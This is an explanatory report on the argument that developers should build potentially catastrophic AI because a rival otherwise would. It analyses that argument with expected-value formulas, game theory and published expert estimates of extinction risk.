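# Building a Dangerous Technology Because a Rival Might: Decision-Making Under a High Chance of Catastrophe

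## The dilemma and the argument for building

Some people who believe that a technology could kill everyone still work on building it. They often argue that if they didn't, a rival would, and the result would be worse. This report calls that reasoning the rival argument. People have used it in nuclear and biological weapons programmes, and today they use it mostly about advanced artificial intelligence. Assessing it requires some decision theory (the study of choice when outcomes are uncertain), game theory (the study of choices that depend on what others choose) and ethics.

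Elon Musk gave a short version of this argument in July 2023, while presenting his new AI company, xAI. It seemed to him that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-like cognitive abilities, was going to happen, so one could "either be a spectator or a participant", and a spectator "can't do much to influence the outcome". Hagy (2023), in *Elon Musk and his archrival Sam Altman are racing*, also reported his remark that nobody should want one company to dominate AI.

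Musk does not think the technology is safe. In 2025 Senator Ted Cruz asked him how likely it was that killer robots would annihilate humanity, and he answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within five to ten years, according to The Spectator's *Elon Musk’s AI predictions should terrify us*. He has been vaguer since. Asked in July 2026 whether the 10 to 20% still held, he gave no figure and said only that the risk is "not zero" (The Economist, *The full-length interview with Elon Musk*, 2026). In December 2026 the Russian newspaper Vedomosti, in *Маск* (2026), reported his view that there is always some chance that natural disaster, world war or AI will bring humanity to the brink of extinction. Other developers have given similar figures. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, at 10 to 25% for a "catastrophic outcome",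 which may cover less than extinction. It also reports that the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton calls all such numbers wild guesses.

### The argument in steps

Written out, the argument has four premises and a conclusion, and people who reject it may be rejecting quite different things.

1. *The technology may well cause catastrophe*, meaning human extinction or a loss as final, which would fall on builder and rival alike. The dispute here is a technical one, about forecasting an event that has no precedent.
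2. *If we hold back, a rival will probably build it.* This is a dispute about another party's abilities and intentions, and about how far those depend on our own conduct.
3. *The rival's version would be more dangerous, or survival under the rival would be worse.* Whose system is likelier to go wrong is a question for engineers, while how bad life would be after a rival's success is a question of politics and values.
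4. *There is no third option.* People disagree here about what is practicable: whether treaties, regulation, joint testing or public pressure could change what the rival does.
5. *So we should build.* Someone could grant all four premises and still dispute, on grounds of logic or ethics, whether this follows and in what sense of "should".

In premise 2, "holding back" means not building and doing nothing else to change what the rival does. Premise 1, taken alone, counts against building, so premises 2 to 4 have to outweigh it. The rival argument is for people who concede the danger. A firm that thought its product harmless could cite ordinary competition as its reason for building and wouldn't need the rival argument.

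Musk's remarks of 2023 contain most of this argument. His case for premise 3 rested partly on the fear of a single dominant company and partly on a technical belief that the safest AI is one built to be "maximally curious and truth-seeking". The phrase about spectators and participants is premise 4. He has since softened that premise. In the 2026 interview he proposed that the leading AI companies speak every few weeks about safety and give competitors a week or two to test each new frontier model before release, with governments stepping in if a company ignored a serious danger. In September 2026 he suggested that China could also agree to mutual testing, according to TRT Haber's *Elon Musk'tan yapay zeka tehdidine esprili yanıt*. Companies would still build under this proposal, but since Musk recommends the testing, he evidently believes that a company can influence its rivals by means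 other than outbuilding them.

In the same interview, Musk made two related arguments that should be kept separate from this one. The first is an argument from futility. "Even if I wanted to stop it, I couldn't," he told The Economist, and he spoke of joining those he could not beat. Futility shows at most that holding back would achieve nothing. It gives no reason to think that building would achieve anything, so the argument for building still needs premise 3.

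The other reason to build is the size of the potential benefit. Musk said that even if there were a stop button, perhaps "we probably shouldn't press it", because the most likely outcome is abundance for all. A stop button would also halt rivals, so anyone who wouldn't press it wants the technology built whether or not a rival exists.

### Companies, states and employees

When a company makes this argument, the rivals it fears are other companies. Musk described xAI as "definitely in competition" with OpenAI, the ChatGPT maker he co-founded in 2015 and left in 2018. The fear is that a careless or overly powerful competitor will build the technology first. This version is easier to doubt than the others for two reasons. Companies in one country live under a government that could restrain all of them at once, so premise 4 is hard for them to defend. They also stand to make a great deal of money.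 Musk's interviewer suggested to him that SpaceX, in its share-offering documents, appeared to expect the vast majority of its revenue to come from AI. A profit motive is a reason to check the premises more carefully than the company may want to, though it does not make the argument false.

When the rivals are states, each usually fears having to live under the other's success. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in February 2023 that a misaligned superintelligence (AI far beyond human performance in nearly all cognitive work, with aims that conflict with ours) could do grievous harm to the world, and that "an autocratic regime with a decisive superintelligence lead could do that too", as Hagy quoted him. No higher authority governs both the United States and China. Musk made this point about Chinese AI models, saying that Washington can forbid American companies to use them but has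 no authority over China or the rest of the world. He also thought Chinese companies had a good chance of leading at some point, given enough computing power. For a state, then, premise 4 depends on whether rivals can reach an agreement and whether each can verify that the other is keeping it.

An employee faces a smaller decision, since one person usually has only a slight effect on the outcome in either direction. If one researcher declines a job, the company will probably hire another. The most immediate "rival" is therefore the replacement, and premise 3 becomes the claim that the replacement would be less careful or less willing to object. Employees also have options that a company lacks, such as working inside to change a policy or leaving and saying why. Jacob Coxon, who had worked as a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic over three years, left and explained his reasons in September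 2026. TRT Haber reported that he said neither company was acting responsibly and that the firms were in an uncontrolled race towards self-improving systems. He also claimed that some of the people building these systems seriously believe the systems could kill humanity within ten years, which would mean that they accept premise 1 and continue the work.

One version of the argument can be used to support another. An employee may say that the company must keep up with its competitors, and the company may say that its country must keep up with China. Answering one version does not answer the others. If a law halted every American developer, American companies would no longer need to keep up with one another, but the argument that countries must keep up with their rivals would remain.

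### Expected value and the notation

Words such as "probably" and "worse" don't specify how probable or how much worse. Decision theorists compare options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. A coin toss that pays 10 dollars on heads and nothing on tails has an expected value of 5 dollars.

The rival argument depends on five quantities. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if the builder builds, *q* the chance if the rival builds instead, and *b* the chance that the rival builds if the builder holds back. Let extinction have a value of 0, and let the outcome where the builder succeeds and humanity survives have a value of 1. Then *v* is the value of the outcome where the rival succeeds and humanity survives, and *n* is the value of a world where nobody builds.

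| The builder's choice | What happens | Chance | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Survival | 1 − *p* | 1 |
| Build | Catastrophe | *p* | 0 |
| Hold back | Nobody builds | 1 − *b* | *n* |
| Hold back | The rival builds, survival | *b*(1 − *q*) | *v* |
| Hold back | The rival builds, catastrophe | *bq* | 0 |

The expected value of building is (1 − *p*) × 1 + *p* × 0, or 1 − *p*. If *p* is 20%, Musk's upper figure, this equals 0.8. Premise 1 is that *p* and *q* are large, premise 2 is that *b* is large, and premise 3 is that *q* is greater than *p* or *v* is less than 1.

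People can disagree about *v* and *n* while agreeing on every probability. Someone who thinks life under the rival would be worse than extinction will give *v* a negative value. Someone who expects abundance from the technology will put *n* well below 1, while someone content with the world as it is may put it at 1 or higher. We can infer a limit on a builder's *n* from whether they would press the stop button. Pressing it gives *n* for certain, so a builder who puts *p* at 20% and would not press it must think *n* is lower than 0.8. That is a strong opinion about a world without superintelligence, and it does not depend on what the rival would do.

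It is easy to underestimate *p*, which has to cover all the danger in a world where the builder builds, including any the builder adds by spurring others on. By Musk's account in The Economist, he created OpenAI as a counterweight to Google, which at the time had "more or less a monopoly on AI". Some of OpenAI's people then left to found Anthropic, which he now regards as the leader. "It seems like my actions have really accelerated AI," he said, adding that he had not intended it. Someone who in 2015 had estimated only the chance of OpenAI's own systems going wrong would have left those later effects out of *p*.

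### Two games

The rival is also making a decision and may be going through the same argument with the names exchanged, but the quantity *b* represents that decision as a matter of chance. In the tables below, each party either restrains itself or races, that is, builds as fast as it can. Each cell gives the builder's payoff first and the rival's second. The numbers are illustrative, and higher is better.

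A choice is dominant for a party if it gives that party a better outcome than the alternative, whatever the other party does. An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no party would gain by changing only its own choice.

The first game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after two prisoners who are questioned separately. Each gains by informing on the other, but both do better if both stay silent than if both inform.

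| Prisoner's dilemma | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Builder races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the rival restrains itself, the builder gets 4 by racing and 3 by restraint. If the rival races, the builder gets 2 by racing and 1 by restraint. Racing is therefore the dominant strategy for both, and in the only equilibrium both race and get 2 each. They would have gotten 3 each if both had shown restraint.

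The stag hunt, or trust dilemma, is named after hunters who can catch a stag only by working together, though each can catch a hare alone.

| Stag hunt | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder restrains** | 4, 4 | 1, 3 |
| **Builder races** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Each party now prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, but the rest of the ranking is unchanged. Neither choice is dominant any more, because each party does best by doing what the other does. There are therefore two equilibria, mutual restraint, which is good for both parties, and mutual racing, which is bad.

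Whether both parties restrain themselves or both race depends on trust, and we can calculate how much trust they need. Suppose the builder thinks the rival will restrain itself with probability *t*. The expected value of restraint is then 4*t* + 1(1 − *t*), or 1 + 3*t*, and that of racing is 3*t* + 2(1 − *t*), or 2 + *t*. Restraint has the higher expected value when *t* is above one half. Different payoffs would give a different threshold.

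The difference matters for premises 2 and 4. In a prisoner's dilemma, the rival will race whatever the builder does, and a promise of restraint is worthless unless something changes the payoffs, such as an enforceable penalty. In a stag hunt, the rival races only if it expects the builder to race. Two frightened parties can then each make premise 2 true for the other, and credible reassurance could be enough to stop them both. People who model the race for advanced AI disagree about whether it resembles either game.

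### Three meanings of "should"

The conclusion that we should build can mean that building is rational for us, that it is best for everyone, or that it is permissible. The prisoner's dilemma shows that the first two can differ, since each party acts rationally by its own payoffs and both end up worse off than if neither had built. Other people also bear the consequences, and neither party's payoff includes their interests.

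A builder may also value things that nobody else would count. *Elon Musk says even if AI ultimately proves bad for humanity* (Hetzner, 2025) reports that, at the launch of an xAI model in July 2025, Musk said AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that even if it was not, "I'd at least like to be alive to see it happen". A wish like that could tip a builder's own decision towards building, even though it could hardly count for much in a decision made on behalf of everyone.

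Building may be wrong even if its expected result is better overall, because on many moral views it is wrong to expose people to a grave risk without their consent. Musk's interviewer in 2026 asked whether he would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10 to 20% chance of blowing up and killing him. "Yes, but let's say you can't do anything about it," he replied, adding that one could only try to make the bad outcome less likely. Unlike a rocket passenger, who can decline to board, most of the people an AI catastrophe would kill have no say in whether anyone builds the system. This is presumably part of what a departing Anthropic employee meant by saying that AI companies are "gambling with our lives", a charge that Tom's Hardware put in the headline of *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'*. A builder could answer the charge by showing that everyone faces a lower risk if it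 takes part, which would require *p* to be smaller than *bq*, the risk from holding back. Even then, it would be an open question whether lowering a risk that others create entitles the builder to impose a risk of its own.

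## When building beats holding back

The rival argument now depends on whether building is worth more than holding back. Building is worth 1 − *p*, as before, and holding back is worth *b*(1 − *q*)*v* + (1 − *b*)*n*. The figures that follow are illustrations, not measurements. They help to work out how sure a builder has to be that the rival will build, and how much that depends on the builder's other opinions.

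We start by assuming that a party that builds is certain to finish before its rivals, and that the first system to succeed or fail determines the outcome. Both assumptions favour the builder, and we drop them later.

### The break-even chance

One can think of building as a bet that the rival would have built anyway. If that is right, the builder has replaced an outcome worth (1 − *q*)*v* with one worth 1 − *p*, and it gains the difference. If it is wrong, nobody would have built, and the builder has given up *n* for 1 − *p*. Building has the higher expected value when the gain, weighted by its chance, exceeds the loss, weighted by its own:

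*b*[(1 − *p*) − (1 − *q*)*v*] > (1 − *b*)[*n* − (1 − *p*)]

Collecting the terms in *b* gives the break-even chance that the rival builds, *b*\*:

*b*\* = (*n* − (1 − *p*)) / (*n* − (1 − *q*)*v*)

Building is better than holding back only if *b* exceeds *b*\*. This holds as long as the builder prefers nobody building to the rival building, which makes the denominator positive. In the table, *n*, the value of a world where nobody builds, is 0.9.

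| Case | *p* | *q* | *v* | Gain if the rival would have built | Loss if nobody would have | *b*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous rival | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Similar rival | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.89 |
| Near-certain catastrophe | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.80 | 0.94 |
| Low risk | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0 | 0 |

We can check the first line by putting its answer back into the original expressions. With a more dangerous rival, building is worth 0.5. If *b* is 0.57, holding back is worth 0.57 × 0.2 plus 0.43 × 0.9, which also comes to 0.5.

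In the low-risk case, building is worth 0.9, the same as a world where nobody builds, so even the slightest chance of a rival makes building the better choice. At a *p* of 5%, the builder would build even without a rival. In general, a possible rival affects the decision only when *p* is greater than 1 − *n*.

When the chance of catastrophe is about even, building is worth 0.5 and a world where nobody builds is worth 0.9. A builder with no rival would lose almost half of what it had, so the only reason to build is that a rival might. If the rival is much like the builder, getting there first adds only 0.05, and building beats holding back only if the odds that the rival would otherwise build are at least eight to one. When catastrophe is nearly certain whoever builds, those odds must be at least sixteen to one.

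A *p* of 20%, the upper figure Musk gave in 2025, falls between these cases. If *q* is 25% and *v* is 0.5, the break-even chance is only 0.19, so a builder can be fairly doubtful that the rival will build and still favour building.

Sometimes the builder should hold back even if it is certain that the rival will build. Suppose *p* is 50%, but the rival is more careful, with a *q* of 30%, and life after the rival's success would be nearly as good, with a *v* of 0.9. The rival's attempt is then worth 0.63 to the builder, and the builder's own attempt is worth 0.5. The formula says *b* would have to be above 1.48, but a probability can't exceed 1. This case fails premise 3, which requires 1 − *p* to be larger than (1 − *q*)*v*.

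The break-even chance is also sensitive to *n*. Against the more dangerous rival, it rises from 0.57 to 0.63 when *n* increases from 0.9 to 1, and falls to 0.40 when *n* drops to 0.7. When *n* is 0.5, the break-even chance is zero, so building can be justified even without a rival.

A world where nobody builds the technology now may still get it later. *AI development incentive gradients are not uniformly terrible*, a 2018 forum post, considers a single project trying to finish by a fixed date. If the project fails, the world continues as before, and the value of that includes the chance of a good outcome later. Someone who expects later generations to be wiser could reasonably value this more than succeeding now.

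### Lowering the chance of extinction

Builders often use the rival argument to make a narrower claim, that humanity is more likely to survive if they build. This claim has a separate condition, that *bq* must exceed *p*. If *b* is 0.9 and *p* is 0.5, *q* has to be above about 0.56.

We can also write the condition as *b* > *p*/*q*. Against the more dangerous rival in the table, *b* must now be above 0.83, up from 0.57. In the low-risk case it must be above 0.67, whereas before any chance at all was enough. In the other two cases *p* and *q* are equal, so building can never lower the risk, because the builder takes on for certain a risk that would otherwise only have been likely to arise.

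The break-even formula gives these stricter thresholds when *v* and *n* are both 1, meaning that the builder cares only about whether humanity survives, not about who builds the technology or whether anyone does. Lowering either value lowers the break-even chance but does not change *p*/*q*. This creates a range of *b* in which building is better by the builder's own values but worse for everyone's survival.

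Suppose that the builder faces the more dangerous rival and thinks it 70% likely to build.

| Outcome | If the builder builds | If it holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 50% | 42% |
| The builder succeeds | 50% | 0% |
| The rival succeeds | 0% | 28% |
| Nobody builds | 0% | 30% |
| Expected value to the builder | 0.50 | 0.41 |

Building comes out clearly ahead of holding back, even though it adds eight percentage points to the chance that everyone dies. The builder avoids a 28% chance of living under the rival and a 30% chance of going without the technology. It risks everyone's survival to get a better outcome if people survive. People who don't mind who wins, or who would gladly do without the technology, share the added risk but gain little or nothing.

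In a June 2026 forum discussion of Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a commenter made the survival version of the argument on the company's behalf. If the chance of catastrophe is between 1% and 80%, the commenter wrote, and a company's better safety work outweighs the speed it adds to the whole industry, then the company minimises the danger by racing. If catastrophe is close to certain, the commenter thought it should stop. The commenter rightly counts the added speed as part of *p*, but also assumes that a less careful competitor is right behind and will catch up, which amounts to setting *b* at 1. If *b* were only 0.7, a company with a *p* of 30% would reduce the danger by building only if its competitor's *q* were above 43%.

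The condition leaves out other ways for humanity to die. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) uses an illustrative background extinction risk of 0.1% a year, which adds up to nearly 10% over a century. A successful superintelligence might remove that risk, which would remain if nobody built one. With *b* at 0.7, counting a 10% background risk raises the danger of holding back from 42% to 45%, still below the builder's 50%. Background risk strengthens the case for building most when the rival is unlikely to build, because holding back is then likely to leave the world without the technology.

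### When both sides build

The analysis so far assumes that only one party's system comes into use. Now suppose both parties build, and either system could cause a catastrophe by itself. Humanity then survives only if both systems turn out well. If the two risks are independent and each is 50%, the chance of survival is 25% and the chance of catastrophe is 75%.

The safety of both systems might instead depend on one unknown, such as whether anyone can control a machine much more intelligent than people. Then either both fail or neither does, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 50%. If one party is more careless, the combined risk equals that party's risk, because its system fails whenever the careful party's would, and in some other cases too.

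The formula stays the same, but the builder has to use a larger *p*. In the next table, *p* and *q* start as the risks from each party's own system, with the same values as before. The last two columns assume that the rival is certain to build too once the builder has begun, and that the builder values surviving both systems as much as its own success.

| Case | First system settles it | Both build, shared unknown | Both build, independent risks |
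|---|---|---|---|
| More dangerous rival | 0.57 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Similar rival | 0.89 | 0.89 | None |
| Near-certain catastrophe | 0.94 | 0.94 | None |
| Low risk | 0 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

"None" means that the builder should hold back even if the rival is certain to build. A value of 1.00 means that building is only as good as holding back, even if the rival is certain to build.

Independent risks weaken the case for building so much because the builder's system no longer replaces the rival's. If the rival is going to build anyway, humanity faces *q* whatever the builder does, so *q* drops out of the comparison. Being safer than the rival therefore doesn't help the builder's case, however careless the rival is. By building, the builder adds a further risk of *p* and raises the value of survival from *v* to 1. Building is worth it only if 1 − *p* is greater than *v*. At a *p* of 50%, the builder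 would have to think life under the rival less than half as good as life under its own success.

When the same unknown determines whether any system would cause a catastrophe, building a second one adds much less risk. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, compares the situation to two neighbours in a house that may be so flammable that a single candle would burn it down. If one lights candles, the other might as well do the same. He thinks the truth probably lies somewhere between this and a model in which the risks add up. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models the risk as entirely shared. Disaster strikes when the leading firm's technology crosses an unknown threshold, so a competitor just behind adds no danger merely by being there. Competition can still be ruinous in that model, because both firms may keep going until disaster is certain if news of a competitor's decision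 to stop travels too slowly.

Even with a shared unknown, the break-even chance against the more dangerous rival rises from 0.57 to 0.71. The builder's system is safer, but the rival's careless one also exists. A safety advantage therefore reduces the danger only if the builder's success stops the rival from building or protects people from what the rival builds.

Some models assume that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent it from arising. In *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from 2026, this means that a safe winner makes everyone safe and a dangerous one can't be undone. A commenter on the post considers what happens without that assumption. If the losing side's AI could still cause catastrophe, then above some level of risk neither side would want to build, even if the other did. That level depends on how likely the loser's system is to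 cause a catastrophe.

The other early assumption, that whoever builds gets there first, also matters. If the first system settles the race and the builder has only an even chance of winning, building against the more dangerous rival is worth 0.35, the average of 0.5 if the builder wins and 0.2 if the rival does. The break-even chance rises from 0.57 to 0.79 against that rival, and from 0.89 to 0.94 against the similar one. A company that enters late and will probably lose can't claim the full benefit of replacing the leader.

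### How published calculations differ

Several people have published calculations of this kind, with very different results. Two of them leave the rival out.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average, and that a successful launch would extend this to about 1,400 by ending death from ageing. Under these assumptions, launching raises their life expectancy as long as the chance of killing everyone is below 97%. In the notation used here, *n* is 40 divided by 1,400, or about 0.03. The limit depends heavily on how much life the technology would add, and would fall to 33% if success gave people only 20 more years. Bostrom counts only the interests of people who already exist and leaves future generations for separate work.

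With *n* that low, the same arithmetic can make a rival a reason to hold back rather than build. The careful rival's attempt from earlier was worth 0.63 to the builder, while the builder's own was worth 0.5. A builder with an *n* of 0.03 wants the technology to exist but would prefer the rival to make it, and so should build only if the chance that the rival will build it is below about 0.78.

Binder's model also has no rival, yet it gives a far lower limit. Launch risk falls by 10% of its current level each year as safety work continues, while the background risk stays at 0.1% a year. The best time to launch is when launch risk reaches about 1%, because another year's work would then remove about as much danger as another year's wait adds. If launch risk is 10% today, that means waiting a little over two decades, which raises the overall chance of survival from 90% to about 97%. Binder points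 out that selfish actors would accept more risk, because they care about their own survival and face more threats to it than humanity as a whole does. A government that saw a 1% yearly chance of its own destruction would launch at a risk of about 9%.

The two limits, 97% and 1%, differ partly because Bostrom counts years of life for people now alive and Binder counts humanity's survival. They differ more because Bostrom's first calculation compares building now with never building, while Binder's compares building now with building later. Bostrom's later calculations also allow waiting, and the best delay is usually a few years, unless the starting risk is very high and safety improves slowly. If holding back means waiting for a safer version, *n* may be close to 1, but the builder can count on that only if no rival launches in the meantime.

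The 2018 post also includes a rival and uses almost the same scale as this report, with a catastrophic AI at 0 and the rival's success worth less than the builder's own. It studies a narrower choice, in which both parties are already building and each decides how much of a fixed budget to move from safety to speed. Moving some of it is worthwhile only if the proportional loss of safety, divided by the proportional gain in the chance of winning, is less than the proportional loss from a rival's victory. The builder would lose 60% of its expected value if the more dangerous rival in the first table won, but only 10% if the similar rival did. To raise its chance of winning by a tenth, the builder could therefore let its chance of a safe outcome fall from 50% to about 47% against the more dangerous rival, but only to about 49.5% against the similar one.

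A commenter corrected an algebra mistake in the post's example of a reckless rival, and the writer accepted the correction. In the corrected version, the builder doesn't mind who succeeds and would have an even chance of winning if it copied the rival completely. It should start cutting safety only if its current chance of winning is below a quarter, however reckless the rival is.

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either race, with a 15% risk of catastrophe, or pause, with no risk. The 15% is based on surveys of AI researchers and covers both extinction and permanent loss of human control. They value a safe win at 1, a safe loss at 1 − *W* and catastrophe at −*C*. On the scale used here, *v* is therefore (1 − *W* + *C*) / (1 + *C*). If the winner takes everything (*W* = 1) and catastrophe is as bad as victory is good (*C*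 = 1), *v* is 0.5. If catastrophe is nine times as bad (*C* = 9), *v* is 0.9, because the worse catastrophe is, the less it matters who wins. The model has no counterpart to *n*, since one of the states still develops superintelligence safely even when both pause. The race also ends with the first success, which Roussel and colleagues list as a limitation because the loser might go on to build its own system.

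The 2026 forum post assigns a value of zero to a world where nobody builds and assumes that losing is as bad as winning is good. If extinction is nine times as bad as winning is good, these payoffs convert to an *n* of 0.9 and a *v* of 0.8. Building is then worse than nobody building once the risk passes 10%, as in the first table.

At the other extreme, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a paper on using AI chips to enforce agreements, treats domination by a rival state as no better than catastrophe. That sets *v* at 0, and *q* drops out of the break-even formula because a builder with this view has no reason to care how safe the rival's system is. The break-even chance against the more dangerous rival falls from 0.57 to 0.44.

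The paper concedes that this valuation is unrealistic, since states would probably rather be conquered by humans than destroyed by AI. It also notes that a more realistic figure could make racing more tempting, particularly at low risk, because a state in its model can race and lose, and a higher *v* makes losing less terrible. In the one-person calculation, a higher *v* always favours holding back because the builder always comes first.

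A builder can also go ahead even though it would prefer that nobody build. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026), firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety, and when there are more than a critical number of competitors, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. The builder facing a 50% risk in the first table is in a similar position whenever *b* is above the break-even chance. It would do better if nobody built, but it builds because it doesn't expect everyone else to hold back.

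Because the inputs are mostly guesses, people can easily arrive at the answer they wanted. *China won't win the AI race* describes how someone who chose the parameters "somewhat carefully" could produce a "sloppy" argument that racing is justified if the parties cannot coordinate. With the similar rival, the answer can depend on a difference of ten percentage points in *b*, and few people could claim to know a rival's intentions that precisely. Holding back is worth 0.52 when *b* is 0.85 and 0.47 when *b* is 0.95, while building is worth 0.50 in both cases.

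## What a near-even chance of extinction means

Most of the examples so far set *p* at 50%. That figure can only be a degree of belief, meaning how strongly a person expects superintelligence to kill everyone, given what they know. An insurer who puts the chance of a house fire at one in a thousand has records of many similar houses, but superintelligence has never existed, so nobody can measure *p*. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes "P(doom)", the usual nickname for such estimates, as a subjective probability for which no standard method exists.

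A degree of belief still has a definite meaning. Someone who puts extinction at 50% thinks it as likely as heads on a fair coin and should weigh options accordingly. We can often test how reliable a forecaster is by checking whether about half of the events they rate at 50% happen. We can't do this with extinction, because it happens at most once and nobody would be left to record it. Survival wouldn't show that the estimate was wrong, since someone who says 50% thinks survival just as likely.

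### How the question changes the answer

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports an autumn 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. The Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research published the study in October 2025, two years after the survey. Different groups of respondents saw different versions of the question about extinction.

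| What researchers estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Chance that human inability to control advanced AI causes that outcome | 10% | 19.4% |
| Chance that the long-run impact is extremely bad (for example, extinction), assuming that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 5% | 9% |

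The median is the middle answer, and the means are higher because a minority gave very high figures. The third line has the highest median, which is odd because losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause the outcome, so it can't be likelier than the outcome itself. It is also odd that the last line has the lowest mean of the four, since assuming that such machines exist should raise the risk. Participants answered that question by dividing 100% among outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad, which may have led them to put less on the worst one.

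Grace and colleagues count effects like these as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They also cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked. The graduates gave much lower estimates after seeing example odds for other unlikely events. But Katja Grace, who leads the surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

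Permanent disempowerment would be as final a loss as extinction, so the first three questions concern roughly what this report calls catastrophe. Other figures cover much milder outcomes. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10% chance of a "catastrophic" outcome within five years, defined as at least a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in financial losses. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) reports that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Such a loss of control might or might not end in extinction.

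The period an estimate covers also matters. Geoffrey Hinton has put the chance of extinction within three decades at 10 to 20% (Royle 2026, *Google DeepMind chief AI officer warns the odds of AI wiping out*). In September 2026 he said that 10% within a decade was "not an unreasonable estimate" (International Business Times Australia, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) lists his estimate as about 50%, without a date. He may have changed his mind or been answering different questions.

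An estimate also depends on what people expect society to do about the danger. The organisers of a public debate at Harvard asked their audience the first question in the table, adapted to include the word "unimpeded". *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median answer between 40 and 60%. The audience had chosen to attend such an event, which probably explains part of the difference from the answers in the table, and the added word may explain some of the rest. Someone who expects governments to step in before the worst happens will give a lower figure than someone told to assume they won't.

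### Which estimates can serve as *p*

In the rival argument, *p* is the chance of catastrophe if the builder goes ahead. Most published estimates are unconditional, so they also account for the possibility that nobody ever builds superintelligence. Someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that anyone builds it, and a 50% chance of catastrophe if so, should give an unconditional estimate of 20%. A company that used this 20% as its *p* would understate the risk by more than half.

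*What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) discusses a model that shows the same gap. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity might survive. Scientific barriers might stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, or humanity might ban the research. If neither happens, the AI might have goals that don't lead it to destroy us, and if its goals are dangerous, people might still detect and disable it. Each protection matters only if the earlier ones have failed. If each then has an even chance of working, the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or about 6%. But if a builder succeeds in making extremely powerful AI, the first two protections have failed, and the chance of catastrophe is 0.5 × 0.5, or 25%.

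People often overlook this difference. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which warns against building superintelligence, said on TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) that the median view among surveyed researchers was a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it". The survey question had no such condition, and it covered disempowerment as well as death. The 15% risk from racing in the model by Roussel and colleagues has the same weakness, because it rests on surveys with no question about racing. People who think superintelligence may never be built should put the risk from racing higher than their general answers suggest.

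Even a properly conditional estimate may not be enough to assess the rival argument. An estimate of the risk "if someone builds superintelligence" blends *p* with *q*, because "someone" could be either the builder or the rival. Premise 3 often depends on the difference between *p* and *q*, but none of the surveys described here asked researchers to compare one developer's system with another's.

### Current estimates

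AI Impacts published a newer round of the survey in September 2026, using answers from December 2024. The median answer to the general question about extinction or comparable disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026). Across three versions of the question, 51% of the researchers gave a probability of at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%.

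A near-even estimate is a minority view among surveyed researchers, since about three-quarters of them put the chance below 25%. These were unconditional answers, so some of those people may hold a higher *p*. Only about 10% of those invited responded, and the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less in the venues the team used to find participants. The answers also don't translate into a policy. Asked what pace of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 34% of researchers chose faster and 34% chose slower.

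The Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly polls AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, comes closer to asking a conditional question. In May and June 2026 it asked for the chance that, by 2100, AI would directly cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of the world's people within five years. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a median expert forecast of 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow, and 10% if progress is rapid and AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The published summary gives no separate figure for extinction, but extinction of this kind would count as such a catastrophe, so the median forecast for it shouldn't exceed 10% in the rapid scenario. A takeover that killed 10% of people or fewer wouldn't count.

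Individual estimates vary far more than these medians. *The Economics of p(doom)* lists the estimate of Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, as 0%. TVW reports that LeCun worries more about "capture and centralized control of AI", which concerns *v* rather than *p*. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind told Fortune that the chance of extinction is "not zero" and that anything more precise would be a guess. Evan Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, puts the chance above 10% within the next decade, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026).

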